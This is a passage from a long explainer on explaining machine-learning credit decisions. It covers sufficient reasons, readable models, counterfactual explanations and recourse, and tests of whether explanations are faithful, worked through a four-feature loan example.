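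Methods for neural networks are further behind. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, cut the time for one traffic-sign network from 185 seconds per image to about 7, and produced what they believe are the first such explanations for a small ResNet, a common type of deep image network. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, scaled up to a network with 17 million parameters. The usual kind of explanation took about seven hours per colour photograph. A looser kind, which sets aside features the solver cannot settle in time, took just under two hours.

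The explanations were also large: the looser kind contained an average of 457 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit. The guarantee covered only changes that made each remaining pixel lighter or darker by at most a quarter of the full range. By 2026, solvers could explain tree models of useful size and modest image networks, but not neural networks close in size to the largest.

Proving that a reason is sufficient does not determine which reason to give, because a decision can have many sufficient reasons. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) found an image with 482,185,073,664 of them under a single tree, some very different from each other. The loan applicant has only two, but a lender could still truthfully quote {H, U, D} and leave out her inquiries, or quote {H, U, Q} and leave out D. Ji and Darwiche favour starting from the "complete reason", which combines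 all the sufficient reasons in one formula. For her, that formula is the exact rule, H and U and (D or Q).

Numerical features need a further step, because "your income was exactly £30,000" is a poor reason even when it is sufficient. Ji and Darwiche describe an extension that gives ranges and alternatives. In their example, a woman's age group and blood type A are enough for a model to flag her as susceptible to a disease. The extended reason adds that blood type B would have given the same result.

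### Unstable, long and unreadable rules

Extracted rules can change for no good reason. H and U are equally good first splits for a tree that imitates the loan model, so one more applicant in the data could decide which comes first. Here both trees can make the same decisions, but with correlated features they may not. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) gives surrogate trees and Anchors 1 out of 5 for stability, and RuleFit and RuleSHAP 3. These scores are the researchers' opinions, not measurements. ChatGPT supplied first estimates, which the researchers revised after reading the literature, and one of the researchers invented RuleSHAP. A lender can get better evidence by rerunning the method on slightly different data and comparing the rules.

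Length is a particular problem for rule sets. RuleSHAP produced between 943 and 2,316 rules for each language model in Sovrano's test. One rule is easy to understand, but reading 2,000 is no easier than reading several hundred small trees. The analyst can raise the penalty to get fewer rules, but this reduces fidelity somewhat.

A short rule can still be hard to understand if its features are hard to understand. "A FICO score of 649 or less" is a single condition, but the score comes from another model, so the applicant still doesn't know what led to the decision. Sovrano's rules use conditions such as "positive > 0.5", where the number comes from asking the language model itself how positively people discuss a topic. The problem is worse with images, because a single pixel has no meaning on its own.

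### Models that need no extraction

A lender that trains a readable model can quote the model's calculation. The oldest type of readable model in credit is the scorecard. For the loan example, a lender could give 2 points each for H and U, 1 point each for D and Q, and refuse anyone with 5 or more. This scorecard makes the same decision as the loan model in all sixteen cases. The lender can also easily find the smallest sufficient reason for a refusal by adding up the applicant's features, starting with those worth the most points, until the total reaches 5.

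The scorecard does lose some information about risk. Someone with only D and Q gets 2 points, the same as someone with only H, although the original model puts their chances of default at 38% and 0.2% respectively. That makes no difference to a lender that only approves or rejects applicants, but it would matter to one that sets interest rates by risk.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones did, as *RuleMatrix* (2018) explains. For the loan model:

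1. If not H, give the loan.
2. Otherwise, if not U, give the loan.
3. Otherwise, if D or Q, refuse.
4. Otherwise, give the loan.

The refused applicant meets the third rule. Quoting it alone would mislead her, because it applies only to people with both H and U.

Ordinary algorithms build rule lists and trees one step at a time and never revise earlier choices. Optimal methods, such as CORELS for rule lists, search for the best complete list. They minimise the error rate plus a fixed penalty per rule, and prove that no other list built from the same candidate conditions has a lower total. With a penalty of 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The proof can take a long time, so these methods work best with short lists and a limited number of conditions.

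Additive models give each feature its own curve, and the score is the sum of the heights. A person can look up each part of the calculation on a graph. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns these curves from many tiny trees, working through the features in turn, and can add a joint term for selected pairs:

score = constant + sum of f(i)(x(i)) + sum of f(i,j)(x(i), x(j))

It could reproduce the loan model's log-odds exactly, with one joint term for H and U. People can still read such terms because a heat map can show two features together, though it could not show five.

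### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for these models in a 2019 article, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the black box in every case, because if it did, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether it is wrong in her case.

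Rudin also argues that simple models can be as accurate as complex ones, at least for tables with meaningful features. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. In Rudin's main example, a rule list with three conditions on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a secret commercial tool used in American courts. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should use a black box if a readable model performs equally well.

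The claim about wrong explanations is strong against surrogates but too broad when applied to all explanations. A solver can prove that H, U and D were enough for one refusal without reproducing the rest of the model. The proof does not show that the model is sensible in other cases, which a person can at least try to judge by reading a scorecard.

Another reply is that people can misread a readable model, for instance by taking a suppressor variable for a sign of default. Supporters of verification would add that tested performance matters more than whether people can follow the calculation. The lender may also have no choice because it bought the model, or an auditor may have to examine one already in use. These replies show that extraction will remain necessary, but they give a lender no reason to choose a black box when a readable model would perform as well.

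### What readability costs in accuracy

Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that almost no readable system of rules suited text or images, which have far too many features. That is still broadly true, although some developers now build language models meant to be interpretable.

For tabular data, how much accuracy the lender loses by using a readable model depends on which one it picks. A single tree can lose a lot. On Craven and Shavlik's heart disease data, an ordinary tree was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the neural network. Rule ensembles do much better. In *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre*, Fokkema (2017) found them about as accurate as random forests on four datasets, while using fewer features.

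Using an EBM often means no loss of accuracy. Its developers at Microsoft reported comparisons in *InterpretML* (2019), using the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For predicting high incomes, the EBM scored 0.928 and the gradient boosting tool XGBoost 0.927. For card fraud both scored 0.981, and for customers leaving a phone company the EBM scored 0.852 and XGBoost 0.828. Logistic regression, the usual basis of scorecards, was within 0.003 of the EBM on card fraud and phone customers but about 0.02 lower on incomes. Developers tend to choose comparisons that suit them, but *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024) reached a similar conclusion. It compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives, using 68,500 training runs on twenty datasets, and found no strict trade-off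 between performance and interpretability.

Foundation models for tables have since raised the standard for accuracy. One of them, TabPFN, is pretrained on millions of artificial tables. It takes a lender's past cases as input and predicts new ones without further training. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues tested it on 29 classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025). On a scale where the best method for each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0, TabPFN averaged 0.939. CatBoost, a strong gradient boosting tool, averaged 0.752, or 0.822 after hours of tuning. This scale stretches small differences, so CatBoost did not necessarily make far more mistakes. But if EBMs are only about as good as gradient boosting, they probably trail TabPFN on small tables too. A version of TabPFN released in November 2025 extended the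 range to 50,000 rows.

A new lender with 2,000 past loans may therefore lose a noticeable amount of accuracy by choosing a readable model, while a large bank with millions of loans and a few dozen well-understood features may lose none. Either can find out by training both kinds of model and comparing them on later applicants. If the black box is more accurate by a useful margin, the lender can still try growing a tree from its outputs and using the tree to make the decisions. On the heart disease data, Craven and Shavlik's extracted tree was right 81.8% of the time, which closed most of the gap between the ordinary tree and the black box.

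## Finding the changes that would have reversed the decision

Even if the refused applicant has the lender's exact rule, she still has to work out what to change. A counterfactual explanation, the kind of statement the Court of Justice hinted at, gives her changes that would have reversed the decision.

The loan model allows three minimal reversals, meaning sets of changes that reverse the decision and include nothing unnecessary. She would have gotten the loan with a longer credit history (removing H), with less of her limit used (removing U), or with neither missed payments nor recent inquiries (removing D and Q together). Removing only D or only Q would not be enough.

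She can't lengthen her history at will, and missed payments usually stay on record for years, so the practical advice is to use less of her limit. But D and Q have the largest Shapley values for her log-odds. A letter that named only those two would leave out the one problem she could fix soon. (Shapley values of the decision itself would have put H and U first.)

### Searching for the nearest approval

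With four yes/no features, anyone can find the reversals by trying all the combinations. For larger models, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search into an optimisation problem:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ is an altered version, f(x′) is the model's score for it, y′ is the score she needs, and d measures the distance between x and x′. The first term grows as the score moves away from the target, and the second grows as x′ moves away from her real data. In practice, the computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. Different random starting points can lead to different answers, so the computer runs the search several times and keeps the best one.

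A counterfactual explanation uses the model's actual output for one altered case. It doesn't need a simplified copy of the model (a surrogate), which could give a different output for that case.

The result depends heavily on the distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest this one:

d(x, x′) = sum over k of |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

MAD(k) is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how much people typically differ on it. Dividing by it gives a £5,000 change in income little weight if incomes vary widely. Adding absolute differences tends to concentrate the change in a few features, whereas adding squared differences spreads it over many.

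Wachter and colleagues compared distances on a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their entrance exam score and their race. For one student with an above-average prediction, they asked what would have made the prediction exactly average:

| Distance | GPA | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Student's real data | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared differences, unscaled | −1.6 | 45.9 |
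| Squared differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

A GPA of −1.6 is impossible. The unscaled distance produced it because GPAs cover a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a large change in GPA adds little to the distance.

For the black students in the same example, the nearest counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to change the result.

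If most people have the same value for a yes/no feature, its MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, count 1 for each category that changes. By that count, the loan applicant is at distance 1 from a loan if H or U changes, and at distance 2 if both D and Q change.

### Fewer, more realistic and more varied changes

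Later methods want more than a short distance. Several of their additions fit into one formula:

minimise: cost(x, x′) + λ₁ × (number of features changed) − λ₂ × log p(x′)

subject to: the model approves x′, and x′ is in A(x)

Here p(x′) is how common such a profile is in the data, and A(x) is the set of profiles that the person could reach.

The second term favours few changes, a property that researchers call sparsity. With fewer changes, each one may have to be larger. In the law school example, leaving the GPA alone meant that the exam score had to fall to 32.4 instead of 33.1. The number of changes is also awkward to optimise because it jumps from one whole number to the next. DiCE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues, therefore leaves it out of the formula and reduces the number of changes afterwards.

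The third term favours realistic profiles. A point just across the threshold may describe a person who doesn't exist, so the nearest realistic profile is often further away. *PAR* (2026), which introduces a method for generating realistic advice quickly, reports this conflict between closeness and realism across the methods it compares.

DiCE adds diversity by searching for k counterfactuals at once. It minimises:

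average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the person − λ₂ × det(K)

K is a table whose entry in row i and column j is 1 / (1 + distance between counterfactuals i and j), and det(K) is its determinant. For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − 1 / (1 + distance)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

Suppose distance is the share of the four loan features that differ. Removing H and removing U lead to profiles that differ in two features, so this pair has a diversity of 0.56. The profiles for "remove U" and "remove D and Q" differ in three features, so that pair has a diversity of 0.67. The second pair gives the applicant two options she can use, while the first gives her only one because she can't change H. But the second pair's average distance from her present situation is 0.375, compared with 0.25 for the first.

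The search by Wachter and colleagues and the original version of DiCE both follow the model's gradient, so they suit neural networks better than the boosted trees common in finance, whose scores change in jumps.

### Changes a person can make

A counterfactual that tells someone to be younger is correct but useless as advice. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to get a different decision by changing features that she can actually change:

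minimise: cost(a; x)

subject to: the model approves x + a, and a is in A(x)

Here a is the action and A(x) is the set of possible actions. For example, age is fixed, the number of credit cards must be a whole number, and a person can gain a PhD but not lose one. Because of these limits, the nearest achievable change that reverses the decision may be further away than the nearest counterfactual, or may not exist.

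For models that use a weighted sum, such as logistic regression, Ustun and colleagues solve this with an integer program, a standard optimisation over whole numbers. In their experiments, each case took less than a tenth of a second. The solver either finds the easiest action that would reverse the decision or proves that none exists. A gradient search can't prove that none exists, because it may miss one that does.

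They measure cost in percentiles. A cost of 0.25 means every workable action moves at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more, compared with the rest of the population. On data about 30,000 credit card customers, a stronger penalty on the model's weights barely affected its accuracy but raised the median cost from 0.20 to 0.39. It also left some people with no recourse, which a lender that checked only accuracy could easily miss. The cause was a feature recording whether a person had *ever* defaulted, and the researchers suggest replacing it with one for recent defaults.

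### Reversals and sufficient reasons

The refused applicant's sufficient reasons are {H, U, D} and {H, U, Q}, and her minimal reversals are {H}, {U} and {D, Q}. Every reversal shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason.

In any model, every reversal shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason. If a reversal and a sufficient reason had no feature in common, the applicant could make all the changes in the reversal while keeping every value in the reason. The reversal would get her the loan and the reason would guarantee a refusal, which is a contradiction.

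*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved a stronger result, minimal hitting set duality. A hitting set contains at least one element from every set in a collection, and it is minimal if no element can be removed. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal reversals, and vice versa. Here, the minimal sets that hit {H}, {U} and {D, Q} are {H, U, D} and {H, U, Q}, which are the two sufficient reasons. In the other direction, the minimal sets that hit both reasons are {H}, {U} and {D, Q}, which are the minimal reversals.

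A feature therefore belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal reversal, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. So a lender can't call missed payments irrelevant just because removing them alone would not have reversed the decision.

The duality also lets a solver compute one kind of explanation from the other, and reversals can be much easier to find. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* shows that a computer can quickly list all the minimal reversals for any tree. It lists the conditions the person fails on the path to each leaf with the opposite decision, then discards every list that contains a shorter one, so there are never more minimal reversals than leaves. Computing the smallest sufficient reason from the reversals is NP-hard, but modern solvers can often do it in practice, according to *Formally Explaining Neural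 Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023).

The duality concerns only which features to change. If {income} is a minimal reversal, some other income would have reversed the decision, but the applicant still needs to know how much income that is.

Ignatiev and colleagues also report a strong correlation between reversals and SHAP's explanations in their experiments, so disagreements like the one in the loan example may be less common in practice than the example suggests.

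### Choosing among true answers

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, examine what has to be true for an explanation that highlights a few features to be useful. They identify four assumptions:

- A change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the real world.
- The training data are enough to compare a change in one feature with a change in another.
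- The features matter only for this decision and not elsewhere in the person's life.
- The model is stable over time, moving further in the recommended direction never hurts, and the outcome is a simple yes or no.

The second assumption affects which answer the applicant receives. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the same job, while a competitor's data might make it $10,000. The two lenders could give the same person different advice, and neither figure measures which change would be easier for her.

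The lender usually chooses which changes to tell the applicant about. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could recommend the changes that lead to the interest rate that earns it the most. An applicant who learns how to get an expensive loan might never find out that paying off some debt would have got her a cheap one. In the loan example, a lender that did not want the applicant to reapply could truthfully tell her that she needed a longer credit history.

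Counterfactuals can also hide the most serious reasons, because a search for easy changes skips features that nobody can change, such as race. Barocas and colleagues contrast counterfactuals with the principal reasons that lenders in the US must give, which better show an applicant what the lender held against her. She may well need both, using the principal reasons to contest the decision and the counterfactual to get a different one.

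Giving the applicant several counterfactuals reduces the lender's control over what she learns, but it also reveals more of the model. Lenders have reason to worry about this, since Ustun and colleagues mention an attempt to reconstruct the German SCHUFA credit score by crowdsourcing.

The third assumption fails when the advice conflicts with the rest of someone's life. A person who needs a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to stay in the old one to improve her credit score. The lender could give better advice if it knew about her health and family, but collecting that information would invade her privacy. It seems better to let her rule out changes herself, as DiCE does.

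The last assumption fails if a model gives better scores to people with two to four years in their job than to those with five or more. Someone who follows the advice to stay longer could then stay too long. This can't happen with the loan model, because removing a problem never raises the log-odds.

### Changing the world instead of the data

"Use less of your limit" doesn't specify an action, because the applicant could pay off some of her debt or ask for a higher limit. Either would remove U, but only paying off debt would reduce what she owes.

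An action also tends to change several features at once. Barocas and colleagues use the example of income and time in a job. Suppose a lender adds income in thousands of pounds to twice the number of years in the current job, and lends to anyone who reaches 50. An applicant who earns £36,000 and has been in her job for four years scores 44. The counterfactual says she would have got the loan with an income of £42,000. If she moves to a new job at that salary, her years fall to zero and her score drops to 42. If she stays and gets a £1,000 raise each year, she reaches 50 after two years, when she earns £38,000.

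Wachter and colleagues knowingly ignored such connections. They argued that accurate causal models are hard to build, and that people also use counterfactuals to look for errors in the data held about them. If a credit agency recorded U wrongly, correcting the record changes U and nothing else. Their method is reasonable for finding such errors but less suited to giving advice.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), proposed searching for the cheapest intervention instead of the nearest profile. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, compare this with a stricter version. Both choose the cheapest action a, but under different conditions:

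causal recourse: P(the model approves her, given x and do(a)) ≥ t

improvement-focused recourse: P(she really becomes a good borrower, given x and do(a)) ≥ t

Here do(a) means that she carries out the action and everything it affects changes too. The required probability of success is t. An action that improves her score without making her more likely to repay can meet the first condition but not the second.

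Both versions require knowing what causes what. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) notes that the full causal model is unknown in practice, so analysts have to infer it from data and further assumptions. A lender that can't do this can still check its advice for obvious side effects, such as the lost years in the job example.

### Advice that stops working

Suppose the loan applicant pays down her debt until U no longer applies. Her log-odds fall to −0.5, so she would get the loan. Before she reapplies, a recession raises defaults and the lender retrains its model. The constant rises from −6 to −5.4, which multiplies everyone's odds of default by about 1.8. Her log-odds rise to 0.1, and the lender refuses her again even though she made the change it suggested.

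A larger change would have given her a safety margin. If she had removed Q as well as U, her log-odds would have been −3 before retraining and −2.4 after. Removing both isn't a minimal reversal, since removing Q was unnecessary under the old model. DiCE builds in a small margin, because its penalty for missing the target disappears only when a counterfactual clears the threshold by one unit of log-odds.

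Retraining a model can invalidate advice even without a recession. König and colleagues cite studies in which retraining on the same data did so. *PAR* reports that counterfactuals from a competing method, LiCE, were closer to the original cases on one credit dataset but often failed when the classifier changed.

The advice can also stop working when many applicants follow it. König and colleagues imagine a company that screens programmers partly by their activity on GitHub, a website for sharing code. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active there, many will use tools that post automatically. Activity then no longer indicates skill, so the retrained model gives it no weight and the applicants are rejected again. The same could happen to the loan model if many applicants removed U by getting higher limits.

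The researchers tested this in several simulations, including one of college admissions based on real data. They retrained the model on a mixture of the original applicants and people who had followed the advice. In the admissions setting, acceptance of people who had followed the advice fell by nearly 80% for both ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse. It did not change for improvement-focused recourse in any setting. The researchers had deliberately made superficial changes easier than real improvements, so this result shows how bad the problem can get, and real lenders may see a much smaller drop.

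Wachter and colleagues proposed a legal remedy, which Barocas and colleagues describe as treating the counterfactual as a promise. A lender would have to approve anyone who made the recommended changes, even if it had since changed its model. This would protect the applicant but could force the lender to make loans it now considers too risky. An expiry date would limit that risk, and the applicant would know how long she had to make the changes.

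### Advice that costs some people more

Two groups can have the same refusal rate even though one has to do far more to get a loan. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on 112,500 people and another on the same data without the 14,380 people under 35. They set both models to approve 10% of applicants. For young adults, the median cost of recourse, which measures how much a refused applicant must change to be approved, was 0.14 under the model trained on everyone and 0.66 under the model trained without people under 35. The difference was smaller for other age groups.

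In another experiment, the difficulty of reversing a refusal differed between men and women with similar predicted risk, although the model did not use gender. Removing a protected feature therefore doesn't guarantee equal recourse. A lender can check for such differences by measuring this difficulty for a sample of refused applicants in each group. Researchers also try to prevent these differences during the search for changes. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026), for example, aims for fairness between individuals as well as between groups.

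### Measuring counterfactuals

The table shows the usual measures for two of the loan applicant's options. The plausibility figures use the same invented past applicants as the comparison of surrogate rules.

| Measure | What it records | Remove U | Remove D and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whether the change gets the other decision | Yes | Yes |
| Number of changes | Features that differ | 1 | 2 |
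| Distance | Size of the change, here as a share of features | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Plausibility | How common the new profile is | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Robustness to retraining | Here, the largest rise in the constant that it survives | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cost | Effort, money or time | Paying off debt | Probably years of waiting |

Across many people, validity is the share of counterfactuals that reverse the decision. *FlowCF* (2026), which presents a method for tables with mixed types of features, averages the number of changes and the distance only over these valid counterfactuals. This is sensible, but a method that fails on all the difficult cases can then look better on those two measures than one that solves them, so it helps to check validity first.

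Plausibility has no agreed formula, so scores from different papers are often not comparable. *Fair Recourse for All* measures plausibility by the error a neural network makes when it reconstructs the new profile. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) uses two separate measures, the distance to the nearest real cases and whether two independently trained models agree on the new decision.

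*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets under the same conditions. No method was best at everything. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which both learn what realistic data look like, almost always produced valid counterfactuals, and the resulting profiles were plausible. CADEX and the method of Wachter and colleagues found closer counterfactuals, but these could be unrealistic. DiCE changed the fewest features. Average computing time ranged from under 1 second for Wachter and colleagues' method to 474 seconds for CEGP.

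The classification results cover only logistic regression and simple neural networks, so a lender that uses boosted trees should run its own comparison. The results also come from stored data. Neither this benchmark nor the experiments by Ustun and König tracked whether real applicants acted on the advice and later got a loan.

Furman and colleagues also tested methods for finding general advice. AReS, which searches for one fixed change that works for everyone, had a validity of only 0.17 on an income-prediction dataset. GLANCE did much better by giving different advice to different groups. If a lender put a single tip for all refused applicants on its website, the tip would therefore probably fail for many of them.

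## Measuring whether an explanation matches the model

A lender can check a counterfactual by running the model once on the changed input, but a list of reasons is harder to check. Suppose the refusal letter gives missed payments (D) and recent inquiries (Q) as the main reasons. A tester could remove those two problems and see whether the applicant's score falls, or remove everything else and see whether it stays high. Both tests are sensible, but they can give opposite results.

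There are many other tests to choose from. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 1,459 papers and found 362 that introduced a metric for explanations or a variant of one. They sorted the metrics into 41 groups, 18 of which directly measure faithfulness. (They call it fidelity, in a wider sense than the fidelity of extracted rules.)

### Removing the named features or keeping only them

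DeYoung and colleagues published the two tests in 2020 for models that classify texts, and called them comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In the notation of Shanklin and colleagues, s(x) is the model's score in favour of its decision and R is the set of named features:

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R)

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, meaning that the model's score falls a lot when the important features are removed. It should also have low sufficiency, meaning that the score hardly falls when only those features are kept. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value means the features were nearly sufficient.

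For the loan applicant, the score is her probability of default, 0.97, and removing a feature means setting it to "no".

| Features named | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and Q | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| H and D | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

An explanation that names the short history (H) and D scores better on comprehensiveness than one that names D and Q, but worse on sufficiency. The difference comes from H, because removing H also removes its joint effect with high use of the limit (U), while keeping H without U adds nothing.

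The explanation with the best score can still be false. D and Q have the best sufficiency of the six possible pairs, but someone with only those two problems has a probability of 0.38 and would get the loan. The lender therefore can't tell the applicant that D and Q were enough for a refusal.

### Checking the size of each contribution

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency ignore the numbers that a feature importance method produces. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats those numbers as predictions of how the score will change:

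infidelity(φ) = average over I of [ φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)) ]²

Here φ is the list of contributions and I is a random change to the input. With yes/no features, φ·I is the sum of the contributions of the features the tester removes. An infidelity of 0 means every prediction was right.

Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt and colleagues in 2020, is less strict. The contributions only have to rise and fall with the changes in the score:

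faithfulness correlation(φ) = correlation over S between [ sum of φ(i) for i in S ] and [ s(x) − s(x without S) ]

S is a random set of features of a fixed size. The best possible value is 1.

Both results depend heavily on how many features the tester removes at once. The table compares two sets of contributions to the applicant's log-odds. The Shapley values for H, U, D and Q are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, and the effects of removing each problem alone are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5.

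| Test | Shapley values | One-at-a-time effects |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, removing one random feature | 2 | 0 |
| Infidelity, removing each feature with a chance of one half | 2 | 4 |
| Correlation, removing one feature | −0.75 | 1 |
| Correlation, removing two | 0.45 | −0.34 |
| Correlation, removing three | 0.95 | −0.92 |

A tester could make either set of numbers look good by choosing the size of S. The one-at-a-time effects are exactly right when the tester removes one feature, because that is how the analyst computed them. They fail on larger sets because they count the joint effect of H and U twice.

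An online catalogue from the German research centre DFKI also lists completeness as a test. Shapley values pass it by definition, so the test can reveal a mistake in computing them, but passing is not evidence that they are the right numbers to report.

### Deletion and insertion curves

If an explanation ranks all the features, a tester can check the whole order. For the deletion curve, the tester removes the features one at a time, the most important first, and records the score after each step. For the insertion curve, the tester starts with everything removed and restores the features in the same order. The area under each curve is roughly the average height:

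deletion = average over k from 0 to n of s(x without the top k features)

insertion = average over k from 0 to n of s(x with only the top k features)

A good order has a low deletion value, because the score falls quickly, and a high insertion value, because it recovers quickly. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the drop in the score instead of the score itself.

Deleting the features in the order D, Q, H, U lowers the applicant's probability from 0.97 to 0.62, 0.12 and then 0.002. This order has a deletion value of 0.34 and an insertion value of 0.36. For the order H, D, Q, U, both values are 0.28. The second order is better on deletion and worse on insertion, so the two measures still conflict when all the features are ranked.

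### Three choices in every test

Shanklin and colleagues argue that each of these tests depends on three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what kind of change in the score counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrote eight tests in terms of these choices, without changing how any test ranks explanations, and found that the tests fall into three families.

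| Family | What should happen if the explanation is right | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The contributions predict or follow the changes in the score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the important features moves the score | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
| Retained support and invariance | The important features alone keep the score high, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency, insertion, PGU |

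PGI measures how far the prediction moves when the tester adds random noise to the important features, and PGU measures the same for the remaining features.

Comprehensiveness and AOPC both count a fall in the model's score as success and take an average, but AOPC uses a series of increasingly large removals, while comprehensiveness uses one.

The researchers also proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank explanations differently from the other two. They built a model with four yes/no features and compared three explanations of the same output. A different explanation scored best on each test. The model's score never falls when a feature is added, so the tests can disagree even when the model behaves normally.

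Such conflicts might arise because researchers have different ideas of what faithfulness is, or because they agree on what to measure and differ only in how accurately they measure it. Shanklin and colleagues favour a third interpretation, that researchers share an idea of faithfulness but the idea is incomplete. All eight tests judge an explanation by the model's own scores, but the definition of faithfulness does not specify what a list such as "D and Q" means.

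The choice of test therefore has to be justified by the form of the explanation, the rules that apply to it and its purpose, because studying the tests alone can't show which one is correct. The researchers illustrate this with a bank's method for writing US credit notices. This seems right for the loan example, since different readers need different tests. An applicant who will use the letter to look for errors in her record needs reasons that pass a dependence test. An auditor who wants to know whether the stated reasons alone could have led to the refusal needs a sufficiency test.

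### Whether the metrics work at all

If the metrics only measure different things, a perfect explanation should still score well on the ones that suit it. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested this with decision trees, which allowed them to obtain perfectly faithful explanations. In two experiments on datasets of 52,000 images, every metric wrongly indicated a lack of fidelity, and even the best was 30% away from the correct value. They concluded that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

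One could reply that "perfect" also depends on what the explanation claims. Suppose a tree for the loan model checks H, U and D, and checks Q only for people without missed payments. It never checks Q for the refused applicant, so an explanation that follows her path through the tree correctly names H, U and D. But removing D alone would not change the decision, so D scores low on a dependence test.

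This reply probably can't explain why every metric failed. At least some of the error likely comes from how the tests work, and tests that remove features have a well-known fault.

### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

A removal test on a photograph blacks out the pixels that an explanation ranks as most important and measures how far the model's score falls. But the altered photograph is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the score may fall because important information is gone or because the black patch is unfamiliar. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) found that this test sometimes rated completely random explanations above good ones.

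Tabular data has the same problem. In the invented population from the earlier sections, everyone has both missed payments (D) and inquiries (Q), or neither. Testing "D and Q" means scoring someone with only H and U and someone with only D and Q, and the population includes both kinds of people. But testing "H and D" means scoring someone with U and Q but not D, and someone with D but not Q, and no such people exist. If the loan model were a black box instead of a known formula, the results of 0.94 and 0.92 could therefore mean very little.

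Results also depend on the baseline, the value that replaces a removed feature. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) applied 14 metrics to nine explanation methods and three dummy methods, such as random maps, and found that changing the baseline significantly affected the results.

### Retraining the model

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes the damaged inputs familiar to the model:

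1. Use the explanation method to find the most important features of every training case.
2. Remove those features and train a new model on what is left.
3. Measure how much accuracy falls. A larger fall means that the method found more of the useful information.

Zheng and colleagues explain that the removal itself can reveal the correct label. If a method blanks out a bird-shaped region in every picture of a bird, the new model can recognise birds by the shape of the blank region. The tester also has to train a separate model for each explanation method, which takes a lot of computation.

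A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a different model from the one that made the decision. If D and Q always occur together, a lender can remove D from all its records and train a new model that is just as accurate, because Q carries the same information. D would then look unimportant under ROAR, although the original model added 3 for it. Dembinsky and colleagues also warn that retraining can change a model in ways the tester does not control.

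### Fine-tuning on random gaps

Zheng and colleagues' F-Fidelity trains a copy of the model a little further on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share of each input. The removed parts don't depend on any explanation, so they can't reveal the answer, and one copy is enough to test every explanation method. The tester then removes a random selection of the features an explanation marks as important, without exceeding the share used in training. If the limit is 10% of an image and an explanation marks 40% of it as important, the tester removes at most a quarter of the marked pixels at a time.

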